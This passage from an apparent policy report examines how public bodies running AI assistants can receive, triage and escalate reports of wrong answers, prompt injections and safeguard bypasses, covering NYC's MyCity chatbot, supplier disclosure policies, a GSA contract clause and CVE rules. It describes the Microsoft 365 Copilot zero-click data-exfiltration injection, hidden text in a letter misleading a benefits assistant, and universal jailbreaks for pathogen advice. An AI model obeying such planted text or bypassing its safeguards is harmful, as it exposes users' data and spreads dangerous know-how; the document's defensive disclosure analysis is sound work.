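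The first visible change was to the warnings on the web page, which now described the chatbot as a beta product and told people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could. The team had changed the page but not the model's output, so the two contradicted each other.

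Readers also sent in their own results. A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and it answered that they could not. The Markup asked the same question twice, word for word, and got two answers drastically different from the lawyer's. The journalists suspected that the city was changing the system. They may have been right, but a model's answers can also vary this much by chance, and without a version number, outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

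The city later improved some answers and seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would take, but in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to city services in general. The Comptroller's audit, published that December, found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers. OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, which dealt with the whole portal.

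A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the press coverage and brought it to him. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, more than 22 months after the first story.

MyCity is evidence that outsiders can find and document faulty outputs well enough for a public body to act on them, but it is weaker evidence that the body can fix them. The city may have fixed many faults that nobody wrote about, but it did not publish a list of reported answers with the cause and status of each. Such a list would have let the Comptroller check whether the chatbot was improving before the city expanded it to more subjects.

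### Whether teams could cope with the volume

Even a good procedure fails if too many reports arrive. Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, describes teams that receive findings invented by AI tools, along with huge numbers of nearly identical reports. A tool may find cross-site scripting in a thousand places on a website and send a thousand reports, when the developers needed only one telling them to check everything that users type in. Meanwhile, people with serious findings cannot get the teams' attention, and some publish or sell their findings instead.

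Munro works for a security testing company and writes from experience, without giving counts. Google's and Apple's decisions to restrict reports in 2026 support his view, but those programmes dealt with ordinary software and paid for findings. The figures on reports about AI products are smaller and older. Google, for example, received about 140 in a year under its narrow rules. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a government assistant that accepts every kind of report, so the claim that such a service would be overwhelmed is plausible but untested.

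Reports about outputs also have an advantage over reports about code, because the team can check whether the reported conversation took place. If the assistant gives every conversation an ID, the team's software can look up the conversation before a person reads the report. Reports that contain an answer invented by an AI tool or a screenshot edited by a person will fail this check. The full conversation also shows whether the user told the assistant to give the wrong answer. Someone could still flood the team with reports of real conversations, but that takes more effort and can be traced in the logs.

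Duplicate reports about outputs are also more useful than duplicate reports of a scripting flaw, which add nothing to the first. If 40 claimants separately report the same wrong appeal limit, the team learns that the fault is common, which affects the fault's priority. The team should merge the reports into one case and keep the count. It should not treat 40 reports from one automated tool the same way, since they show only how often the tool queried the service.

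Munro suggests excluding findings produced by AI, or at least requiring finders to combine similar ones. Excluding them would be a mistake for AI services, because a finder needs an automated tool to ask a question 149 times, and the result is much better evidence than one screenshot. Combining them works well, because the triage team wants one report that gives the number of tries and the number of failures.

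Some senders of automated findings can also do more of the checking themselves. Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software and works with outside security firms, which triage the findings and notify the software's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). A public body could ask companies that test its assistant at scale to arrange similar triage before reporting. It could not ask this of a claimant, so it would still need staff to read ordinary complaints.

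The agency needs a single place to receive all reports, even though a separate queue for faulty outputs would save the security team time. The security team can quickly check each report for attackers and exposed data, after which most complaints about answers can go to the people who run the assistant, who would have to deal with wrong answers anyway. This check is the only extra work for the security team, and the planning officer's summary shows why it is worth doing.

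### What would settle the question

A trial on one busy government assistant would provide most of the missing evidence. The public body running it would accept all four kinds of report for six months and publish how many arrived, how many matched a real conversation and how many were valid. It could use Anthropic's dashboard for its open-source work as a starting point, since that separates "candidates" (every distinct crash or suspected flaw before triage) from the true positive rate. The trial should also record how many staff hours each kind of report took and whether replies to ordinary security reports slowed.

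Those figures would show whether a team can handle its workload, but not whether it triages reports well. To test that, two teams could independently triage the same 200 reports, using the same logs, and compare the owner and priority they chose for each. If they mostly agreed on security flaws but often disagreed on wrong answers, supporters of the narrow view would have a strong case for keeping wrong answers out of a VDP. If they agreed about equally on both, the remaining argument would be about staffing.

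Reports of wrong dates and amounts would probably do well in such a trial, because someone can look up the correct answer. Reports about bias and tone would probably do badly, and a body might reasonably accept them only as suggestions for testing. The results should include every report closed as "not reproduced", with the number of attempts to reproduce it, so that outsiders can see how many of those faults turned up again.

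## Whether a report can reach the supplier that can fix the flaw

The benefits agency that triaged four reports in one morning could fix the wrong appeal limit itself, because the error came from the search, which the agency controls. If the search had found the current page and the model had still answered "two months", only the company that trained the model could have corrected the model itself, and the agency might never have dealt with that company. An agency may pay an integrator, which pays a cloud host, which has its own agreement with the model's supplier. To reach the supplier, a report has to pass through the integrator and the host or bypass them.

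### Five routes to a supplier

| Route | Reports it suits | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's security contact | Ordinary security flaws, and prompt injections that expose data or trigger actions | Nothing beyond what the supplier promises in its own disclosure policy |
| The supplier's model-safety address or bounty | Safeguard bypasses, and sometimes harmful outputs | Nothing; the terms of a bounty may bind the finder more than the supplier |
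| The deploying body's contract manager | Any fault that breaches the contract | Whatever the contract provides, but only from the company that signed it |
| The integrator or cloud reseller | Faults in the connecting software, and model faults that it can forward | Whatever its own agreement with the model's supplier provides |
| A national coordinator | Security flaws, especially those that affect several organisations | No repair, though it may publish the flaw if the supplier stays silent |

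The security contact and the model-safety address lead to people who can understand the fault, while the contract manager talks to people who could lose money over it. A deploying body usually needs both routes, because an account manager cannot do much with a log of 150 test questions and a security engineer has little reason to care about a contract clause. If both messages carry the same reference number, the supplier's staff can find out that they concern the same problem.

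The integrator may be able to end the harm without the model supplier's help. It can strip hidden text from documents before the model reads them, switch to another model, or go back to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one. These measures don't repair the original model, but they may be enough to protect the people using the assistant.

The national coordinators CISA and New Zealand's NCSC have no general power to make a company retrain a model, although the prospect of publication after 45 days puts pressure on a supplier that cares about its reputation. Coordinators also deal mainly with security flaws, so they would probably leave an error such as a wrong appeal limit to the agency.

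The deploying body should write down its routes for reporting flaws to suppliers before launch, with a named contact for each layer of the service and the account number that the supplier will ask for. Otherwise, staff may spend the first day after a serious report finding out who trained the model.

### How many suppliers have a way in

The best evidence on suppliers' reporting channels comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers compiled a list of 264 companies from nine categories of AI product listed by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in the standard file where websites give a security contact, on the main bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site. Two of the researchers separately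 coded 100 passages about AI, and their agreement was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The data run to August 2025.

The researchers found no channel of any kind at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). A few of these may have a contact that the researchers missed, but a finder would probably miss it too. About 40% of the 264 pay rewards for reports, and 16% run a disclosure programme without rewards. Another 21 companies give only an email address or similar contact.

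The share of companies with no channel varied widely around the average: it was 8% among those that provide models and 68% among those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. A public body that deploys a model is therefore more likely to find a channel for its report at the company that trained the model than at some of the companies between them.

A company with a reporting channel may not accept reports about AI. Only 48 companies have policies that mention AI flaws or products, which is 18% of all 264 companies, or 29% of the 168 that have a channel. The others may still accept such reports. Cursor's policy does not mention AI, for example, but the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its coding assistant.

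The study's figures on which flaws are in scope come from smaller numbers still. This table gives the counts for six kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
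| Safeguard bypass | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (the model makes something up) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the policies that mention the flaw, not of all suppliers. The 27% for bypasses represents three suppliers that explicitly accepted reports of them, about 1% of the sample. Only one supplier accepted reports of hallucinations, the category closest to a wrong appeal limit.

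Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving these suppliers. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the suppliers accept reports of such problems through their disclosure policies. The difference is probably exaggerated because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quietly patched data leak. Even so, if a public body that deploys an AI service receives mostly complaints about its answers, most suppliers' disclosure policies will not cover them.

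A deploying body can answer some of the suppliers' reasons for excluding AI reports. Eight suppliers cited too little demonstrable impact, and five cited faults that nobody could reproduce reliably. An agency can state that 400 claimants a month receive the wrong limit and attach the results of 150 attempts to reproduce the fault. It can do much less about the seven suppliers who consider the behaviour normal for a model, or the two who say they cannot patch it.

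The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles:

- *Proactive* (46 companies, 17%). Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed guidance on AI reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, keep AI issues out of the main programme but provide another channel for them.
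- *Silent* (115 companies, 44%). Their policies have nothing on AI, although 49 of them use a bounty platform whose own form has a category for AI flaws.
- *Restrictive* (103 companies, 39%). Only seven of these refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the companies with no channel at all.

The "restrictive" label therefore makes suppliers look more hostile to AI reports than they are, because most companies in that group have never set up a channel. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but only 48 policies mention AI. The difference is too small to affect the overall picture.

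A bigger limitation for public bodies is that the sample excludes companies that sell AI consulting and those that merely install a chatbot on their websites. It may well also exclude a small firm that connected a council's assistant to somebody else's model. The researchers' preliminary look at smaller suppliers using off-the-shelf AI suggested that these suppliers had not yet adopted policies on AI flaws, so a council's position could be worse than the 36% figure implies.

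Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another company's model either run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to the model's supplier, or name the AI services they depend on and direct finders to the right policies. A deploying body should want its integrator to do both. Directing a finder to the supplier's policy is not always enough, because the supplier may ask for logs that only the integrator holds.

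### What six large suppliers accept

Most government assistants will probably run on a model from a large supplier, and these companies differ more than their similar-looking policies suggest.

| Supplier | Ordinary security flaw | Safeguard bypass | Other harmful or false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty | A bounty for bypasses involving weapons of mass destruction, by application | Outside the bounty; a separate channel without rewards |
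| Anthropic | A security disclosure policy | A similar bounty by application, a public form for biological threats, and an open programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Invites reports of safety concerns about its models |
| Google | Reward programmes | Feedback function in each product | Feedback function in each product |
| Meta | Bug bounty | Excluded | Excluded |
| Microsoft | Security response centre | The same centre, depending on what the model produced | The same centre, for problems on its content list |
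| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Bug bounty | A safety email address | The same address |

The entries combine the policies Piao and colleagues collected in 2025, Microsoft's content classification, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account. Google and Meta explain in detail which AI security flaws they want reported, but they exclude most reports about model output. It is therefore fair both for Piao and colleagues to place the two companies in their most supportive group and for Barton-Cooper and Gleave to criticise them for excluding bypasses.

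A deploying body also cannot tell from an address in a table whether anyone reads the messages sent there. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he reported a bypass involving chemical weapons to xAI in October 2025, so a council that writes to the same address about benefit rules should not expect much of a response.

Personal contacts help only up to a point. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and never guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. A national tax authority with a large contract might get similar treatment, but a council almost certainly won't if it has a two-person digital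 team and is missing from the supplier's records because an integrator holds the account.

None of the disclosure channels in the table was set up for a customer whose assistant misreads benefit rules. That customer would normally contact technical support, which is a safe place to report a wrong answer that no attacker caused. The planted letter in the benefits agency's queue should not be reported there, for the reasons in CISA's July 2026 guide.

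### What a contract can require

A contract can require at least the company that signs it to do what it would otherwise do voluntarily. The most detailed recent example is a clause on large language models from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government. GSA published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until August 3, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The final version took effect on October 19.

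According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA did this through a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to include the clause in the Multiple Award Schedule from November 6. Other agencies also use this catalogue of pre-agreed contracts.

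The two accounts describe several terms that would help an agency with a reported flaw:

- The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause.
- Within seven calendar days, it must disclose any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the outputs less truthful or the performance worse.
- The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety.
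- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- If the contractor's own terms of service conflict with the clause, the clause takes precedence.

The seven-day notice would help a triage team tell whether the model has changed since the finder used it. The right to run assessments should also protect an agency from complaints of misusing the service if it sends the same question 150 times.

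The right to suspend became stronger between the June draft and the final version. According to Will, the draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which would have invited disputes about when that had happened. The final text has no such limit. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before taking the more serious step of terminating for cause. After such a termination, the final clause caps what the contractor owes towards decommissioning at 25% of the affected order's value.

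Nearly all the duties in these accounts concern what the contractor must tell the government. Neither account describes a duty to acknowledge an agency's report, pass it to the company that trained the model, or repair the fault by a certain date. The 72-hour deadline applies to violations of the clause, and a model that gives one wrong date in fifty may not violate it.

The clause may also fail to reach the model's developer. The contractor has to pass its terms on to subcontractors, but the final version counts a company as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. During the consultation, an Nvidia executive argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for protecting data. But if a cloud host runs the model on its own machines and the developer never sees the agency's questions, the developer appears to fall outside the clause,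 although nobody else can retrain the model.

A deploying body anywhere could ask for terms that fill these gaps:

1. The supplier names a monitored contact for faults in the AI service, including faults with no attacker.
2. A person acknowledges each report within three working days.
3. If another company controls the faulty layer, the supplier forwards the report within the same three days and passes back that company's reference number.
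4. The supplier gives a written decision by an agreed date, with reasons if it refuses to act.
5. The supplier tells the body about serious faults that other customers have reported in the same product, once it can safely do so.
6. The same terms apply to every company in the chain, whether or not it handles the body's data.

The CVE Program's current rules have useful wording for the second term. They require organisations that assign CVE numbers to keep an administrative contact who responds in a timely manner, and automated replies do not count. A model supplier with millions of customers may refuse to sign these terms for one council. The integrator probably will sign, because it wants the contract, and the forwarding duty then gives it a reason to negotiate something similar with the supplier. Councils that buy together would have a better chance of getting the supplier to sign.

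### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025

Reporting mostly worked in one well-documented case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an attacker could make Copilot send out sensitive information without the victim clicking on anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft that month and kept the details private until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw.

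Microsoft reserved a CVE number on April 9, according to the copy of the public record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It applied fixes on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). On June 11 Microsoft published the record and an advisory, and Aim published its findings. By June 14 CISA had added its assessment that there was no known exploitation, that criminals could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was total.

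The finder was a specialist company, the flaw exposed data, and the supplier owned the whole service, so the report did not have to pass through an integrator. Even with those advantages, about five months passed between the report and publication. Customers had no part in the process. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft told them the patch was already on its servers and they did not have to do anything.

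That advice was right about the repair, but a public body might still have had reason to act. Between January and May, an authority that knew of the flaw could have switched Copilot off for staff who handle child protection files. Afterwards, it might have wanted to search its logs for signs of an attack, especially if it held very sensitive files, even though Field Effect reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

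The public record would not have helped much with such a search. It describes the flaw in one sentence, as an "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The affected version is listed as a dash, because customers of a hosted service do not install versions. The record does not give the period when customers were exposed. Anyone searching would have to learn which log entries to look for from Microsoft's advisory or Aim's own account.

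The record also contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US standards agency NIST. The two assessments differ on whether the damage could spread beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. An agency that prioritizes flaws by score would have treated this one differently depending on which score its software displayed.

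### How other customers learn of a hosted flaw

A few years earlier, a flaw like this might never have received a CVE number. CVE records were developed around software that customers install, and customers use the number to find the right patch. In 2019 the CVE Program changed its rules to allow numbers for cloud flaws that customers or others in the industry had to act on. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company therefore used CVE numbers when it wanted someone to act. If Microsoft could fix a cloud flaw alone, customers would usually not see a CVE record for it.

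Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, when its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced CVE records for cloud services. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes the company's promise to issue them for critical flaws whether or not customers have to act. The Copilot record resulted from that policy. But the promise covers only critical flaws, so Microsoft could fix a similar flaw that needed one click, which it rates "Important", without publishing a record.

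The Copilot record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), this means that every known affected product exists only as a fully hosted service, with no version that customers can install on their own machines. A security team can use the tag to separate records that call for a patch from those that call for checking whether the organization used the service while it was vulnerable, and for what.

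The rules also limit a supplier's ability to keep a flaw out of the CVE system. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* explains that since 2024, the organisations that assign CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the product is a cloud or AI service. The supplier usually gets the first opportunity to assign the number. If it declines, another authorised organisation can assign one, and the supplier can only dispute the record afterwards. Under the rules in force since August 25, 2026, a supplier also loses its first opportunity if every way of requesting a number comes with terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. A company that accepts AI reports only under a strict confidentiality agreement could lose its first opportunity this way.

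Many AI flaws get no CVE record, because the CVE Program advises against assigning CVE numbers to behaviour with no security impact, such as giving the wrong time limit for an appeal.

A safeguard bypass probably gets no identifier either. The rules advise against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation as a vulnerability, unless the protective technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. That wording predates much of the argument about jailbreaks and may not have been written with them in mind, but it describes a safety classifier rather well. A supplier could still decide that a particular bypass is a vulnerability, and under the rules, other numbering organisations should normally agree with that decision.

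CVE records can therefore warn other customers about a prompt injection that leaks files, but not about most of the faults that members of the public will report. For those faults, customers depend on what the supplier sends them. Microsoft's *Understanding service health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* describes the service that notifies users of Azure, its cloud platform, about vulnerabilities. If an integrator holds the Azure account, the council it works for may never see these notifications, so the council should ask for copies in the contract.

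### What to do when a supplier is silent or refuses

Aim Security got a repair from Microsoft. A deploying body that gets nothing needs an order of escalation that it has agreed in advance, because in the middle of an incident someone will always want to give the supplier a few more days. A workable order would be:

1. *On the first day*, restrict the affected feature if the fault could expose data or cost people something they cannot get back. Send the evidence to the supplier's security or model-safety contact, and send the same reference number to the contract manager and the integrator.
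2. *After three working days without a reply from a person*, ask the integrator or reseller to raise the matter through its own account. The contract manager sends the supplier, or whichever company signed the contract, a written notice that cites the relevant term.
3. *After seven days*, take a security flaw to the national coordinator. Go at once if someone is exploiting it or if other organisations are probably exposed.
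4. *After 30 days, or on a refusal*, have a senior official ask for written reasons. Meanwhile, put a longer-term workaround in place, such as a filter, a blocked topic or another model.
5. *After 45 days*, decide whether the service can stay on with that workaround. If it can't, switch off the affected part or the whole service, and start looking for a replacement.

The three days for acknowledging reports and the 45 days for publishing without the supplier's agreement follow CISA's own timings. The other intervals are a matter of judgement. A public body should shorten all of them for a fault that is hurting people now.

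A refusal is easier to deal with than silence, because it usually comes with a reason. If the supplier could not reproduce the fault, the agency can send the recorded version, the settings and the number of tries. If the security team replies that the report concerns model behaviour, the agency can send it to the model-safety address and mention the first team's reply. If the supplier accepts that the fault exists but will not repair it, more evidence will not help and the agency should go straight to a workaround. If the supplier refuses to issue a CVE record for a security flaw, the agency can also ask another numbering organisation for one, which gives other customers a chance to learn of the flaw.

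Switching off the whole assistant can also harm claimants, which its critics tend to overlook. Without it, claimants may wait an hour on the telephone, give up, or get an answer from an official who is also sometimes wrong. The agency should compare the assistant with what those people would do without it. In the case of the appeal limit, displaying the correct limit beside the chat window removes most of the harm and keeps everything else running. But if an assistant can send strangers' case files to an attacker, a notice will not help, and the agency should switch the feature off even if the telephone queue doubles.

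A faulty assistant can stay online for as long as New York City's MyCity chatbot did if no date is agreed for deciding whether to take it down. Someone in the deploying body should have the authority to take the service down at any hour, and should know in advance whether the body must keep paying while it is off. The body also needs a tested fallback. Customers had only hours' notice when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, so a body may need the fallback even if it never decides to take the service down itself.

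Switching to another model is often the best compromise, where the platform allows it. But a hurried switch to fix one bad answer could introduce several others, so the agency should run its saved test questions on the new model first.

### Testing the routes

All of this evidence comes from published policies, contract summaries and a handful of individual reports, so it does not show how often a public body's report will reach somebody who can act on it. Piao and colleagues checked whether channels existed but did not send anything through them. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI concerns a single report from a researcher who was not a customer.

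A group of public bodies could test fairly cheaply whether reports reach the supplier that can fix the flaw. Twenty bodies could each pick five real faults that they had already traced to a supplier's model. They would report some directly to the supplier and others through the integrator, then record when a person first replied, whether the report reached the company that trained the model, what that company decided, and when the fault stopped appearing. Only half of the bodies would have contracts that require reports to be forwarded, so the results would also give some idea of whether such terms make a difference. The analysis would need to allow for the possibility that bodies that negotiate better contracts are also better at chasing suppliers.

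Each possible result would call for a different remedy. If most reports got lost at the integrator, requiring integrators to forward reports would be the priority, and a new national reporting system would do little good. If reports reached the model's supplier and nobody there answered, public bodies would have a good argument for a stronger coordinator or a legal duty to respond. If suppliers answered quickly but agreed to fix only security flaws, a faster route would not help, and public bodies would have to rely on their own filters, notices and choice of model.

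Repeating the 264-company study and including the integrators that sell to government would also help. The existing data predate Google's separate AI reward programme and Anthropic's open programme for cyber bypasses. In the meantime, any public body can test its own reporting chain by sending its integrator a harmless report, clearly marked as a test, and asking for the model supplier's reference number.

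## Who else may be told, when, and with what legal protection

Even after a report reaches the right supplier, the finder may have to keep it confidential. Suppose a health ministry runs its public assistant on a model, and someone finds a universal bypass that gets the model to give detailed advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The ministry would want to know, as would other suppliers whose models may have the same weakness. Whether the finder may tell them depends largely on which of the supplier's programmes received the report.

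### The dispute over secrecy

Suppliers have good reason to want publication delayed. A published bypass may be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, whereas someone who reads about a software flaw usually has to write an attack before they can use it. If the bypass works on several models, publication also exposes suppliers who have had no warning.

Researchers mostly accept confidentiality for a limited time but object when it never ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an older practice in which finders kept quiet for a few months while the organisation fixed the flaw, but could still warn affected parties privately. An open-ended agreement can stop them from warning governments or other suppliers, and it hides how quickly the supplier responds. It may also discourage finders from reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many publish their bypasses on X instead, and quote a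 user who thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". This evidence is anecdotal, but a confidentiality rule partly defeats its purpose if it leads some finders to publish immediately.

Suppliers can also warn one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that model developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, so they may learn of a vulnerability even if its finder does not tell them. But outsiders cannot see how much members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that information.

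Experience with ordinary software gives some reason to doubt that suppliers fix flaws quickly when they control the disclosure date. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding serious flaws, reports that Google researchers let suppliers choose that date for more than a decade, and that many repairs took over six months and some never came. Project Zero favours deadlines, so it is not a neutral source, but it was describing reports made by its own colleagues.

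### What the biology bounties forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal bypasses that draw out dangerous biological information, and both require a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five test questions. The agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but still required the agreement.

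Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a bypass, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them, so it could publish a bypass that the finder is still barred from disclosing.

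Other programmes are much more open:

| Programme | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | No; the agreement covers all findings | The public terms give no exception |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Only with Anthropic's express consent | The public terms give no exception |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
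| Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes, if their services have similar flaws |

The full agreements may contain exceptions that the public terms leave out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may tell a second supplier about a bypass that works on both suppliers' models.

The more open terms also have a gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, supports a finder's right to publish and asks finders to report shared flaws to every affected organisation. But finders must wait for written notice from Anthropic before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice. The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's security bounty repeat this condition. Transluce, by contrast, normally sets a 60-day limit and may warn other developers. It may also give no advance notice to suppliers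 with a pattern of retaliating against researchers. But it acknowledges that a confidentiality agreement signed in return for special access could override these rules.

A finder who wants to remain free to warn the health ministry should probably give up the $35,000 and use Anthropic's public form for biological bypasses. The form's page mentions no confidentiality agreement, but it also does not say when a finder may publish. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes bypasses, so it does not offer the same choice.

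Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep the harmful answers and full prompts secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Finders could also tell government bodies and other affected suppliers. These seem the best available terms because they protect the text that an attacker could paste. A skilled attacker may still be able to rebuild the bypass from a general description, so someone would have to check each description before publication.

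Suppliers can loosen a confidentiality agreement after people have signed it. In 2026 Anthropic began letting members of Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive cyber security, share findings with other companies' security teams and the public. According to Tech Brew, the members include around 50 technology and finance companies and the Pentagon, and partners had first asked for the confidentiality. The findings concern flaws in ordinary software, which are easier to share safely than instructions for a weapon.

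### Why the usual embargo fits badly

An embargo on an ordinary software flaw normally lasts until the supplier has a patch, and often a little longer so that customers can install it. The supplier of a hosted model can add a filter or change an instruction within hours, and every customer gets the change at once. In its account of its model safeguards, Anthropic describes "rapid response options with different tradeoffs" for dealing with bypasses. Once such a change is live, most customers have nothing to install, so the supplier has less reason to keep the flaw under embargo.

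A small change in wording may get past the filter, though, and retraining the model can take far longer. Google argues that these problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. Both could be right if the quick methods stop known techniques and the long-term work makes the model harder to fool in new ways. An embargo agreement should specify which repair ends it. Ending the embargo once the filter is in place may show attackers where to look for a variant, while waiting for retraining could keep the finder silent through several model releases.

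Suppliers cannot fix every copy of a model. A customer may be using an older version, and nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. Transluce says it may permanently withhold dangerous details about such models, because publishing them would mainly help attackers. It may also withhold some of its prompts to test whether a supplier has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples.

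When several models share a flaw, their suppliers may fix it at different times. Suppose one supplier blocks the pathogen bypass in two days, another takes six weeks and a third never replies. Publishing after the first repair exposes the other two companies' models, but waiting for all three lets the silent company delay publication indefinitely. Fixing a publication date at the start avoids both problems, and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could set it. On that date, the finder could name the affected models and describe the risk but withhold the prompt.

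Many faulty outputs need no embargo. Disclosing that the benefits assistant gave the wrong appeal limit, for example, helps claimants without helping attackers. The agency should correct the error publicly on the first day, even if the supplier is still working on the model.

### Shorter deadlines for ordinary software

Deadlines for ordinary software are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would cut its usual period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software and reports to suppliers and maintainers from January 1, 2027. Anthropic has set no comparable deadline for repairing faults that outsiders report in its own models.

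Anthropic's two reasons were that AI models can now help to write repairs, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. If there is a 5% chance each week that somebody else finds a particular flaw, the chance is about 20% over 30 days and 48% over 90. At 1% a week, the figures are 4% and 12%, so a long embargo adds much less risk. Anthropic says rediscovery is rising but does not say how common it is, so the real rate is unknown.

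Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows an extra 14 days if a fix is under way, and shortens the target to seven days if someone is already exploiting the flaw. After a patch is released, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. When a pattern affects many projects at once, it aims to notify everyone affected before the finding becomes public. Notifying everyone in time is also the hard part of handling a bypass that works on several models.

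Public bodies could adopt the 30-day deadline for flaws in a hosted service that the supplier can quickly block with a filter. They would be unwise to apply it to flaws that require retraining, because a supplier that cannot retrain a model in 30 days may declare a filter a complete repair.

### What a public body may do with a report

A public body that receives a report has to decide whether to share it with other agencies, tell the public, release it on request or keep it for its own use.

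It is usually right to share a report with other agencies that use the same product. An agency that adopts CISA's policy template tells finders that it may pass a report to CISA if the flaw affects all users of a product or service, and promises not to share the finder's name or contact details without express permission. Other agencies seldom need those details. If hidden text in a landlord's letter has misled one authority's AI benefits assistant, a neighbouring authority needs to know which integrator and model version were involved, what to look for in its own files and which feature to switch off, but it does not need the letter itself.

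The software platform GitHub offers finders a stronger promise, which a public body could copy. Before passing even anonymous details to an affected company, GitHub tells the finder and gets the company's commitment not to take legal action. Getting that commitment could take weeks, so a public body would need an exception for urgent warnings. The body should also not sign supplier confidentiality terms that would prevent it from warning other agencies. The exceptions Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for finders would be just as useful in a government contract.

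Users need to be told about a flaw if they can do something to protect themselves. The benefits agency could write to the 400 claimants a month who received the wrong appeal limit, if its logs show who they were. If a prompt injection exposes case files, the agency might switch off the feature, explain only that there is a security problem, and publish the details after the repair. But an embargo cannot postpone a legal duty. UK data protection law, for example, requires an organisation to tell people without undue delay if a data breach puts them at high risk.

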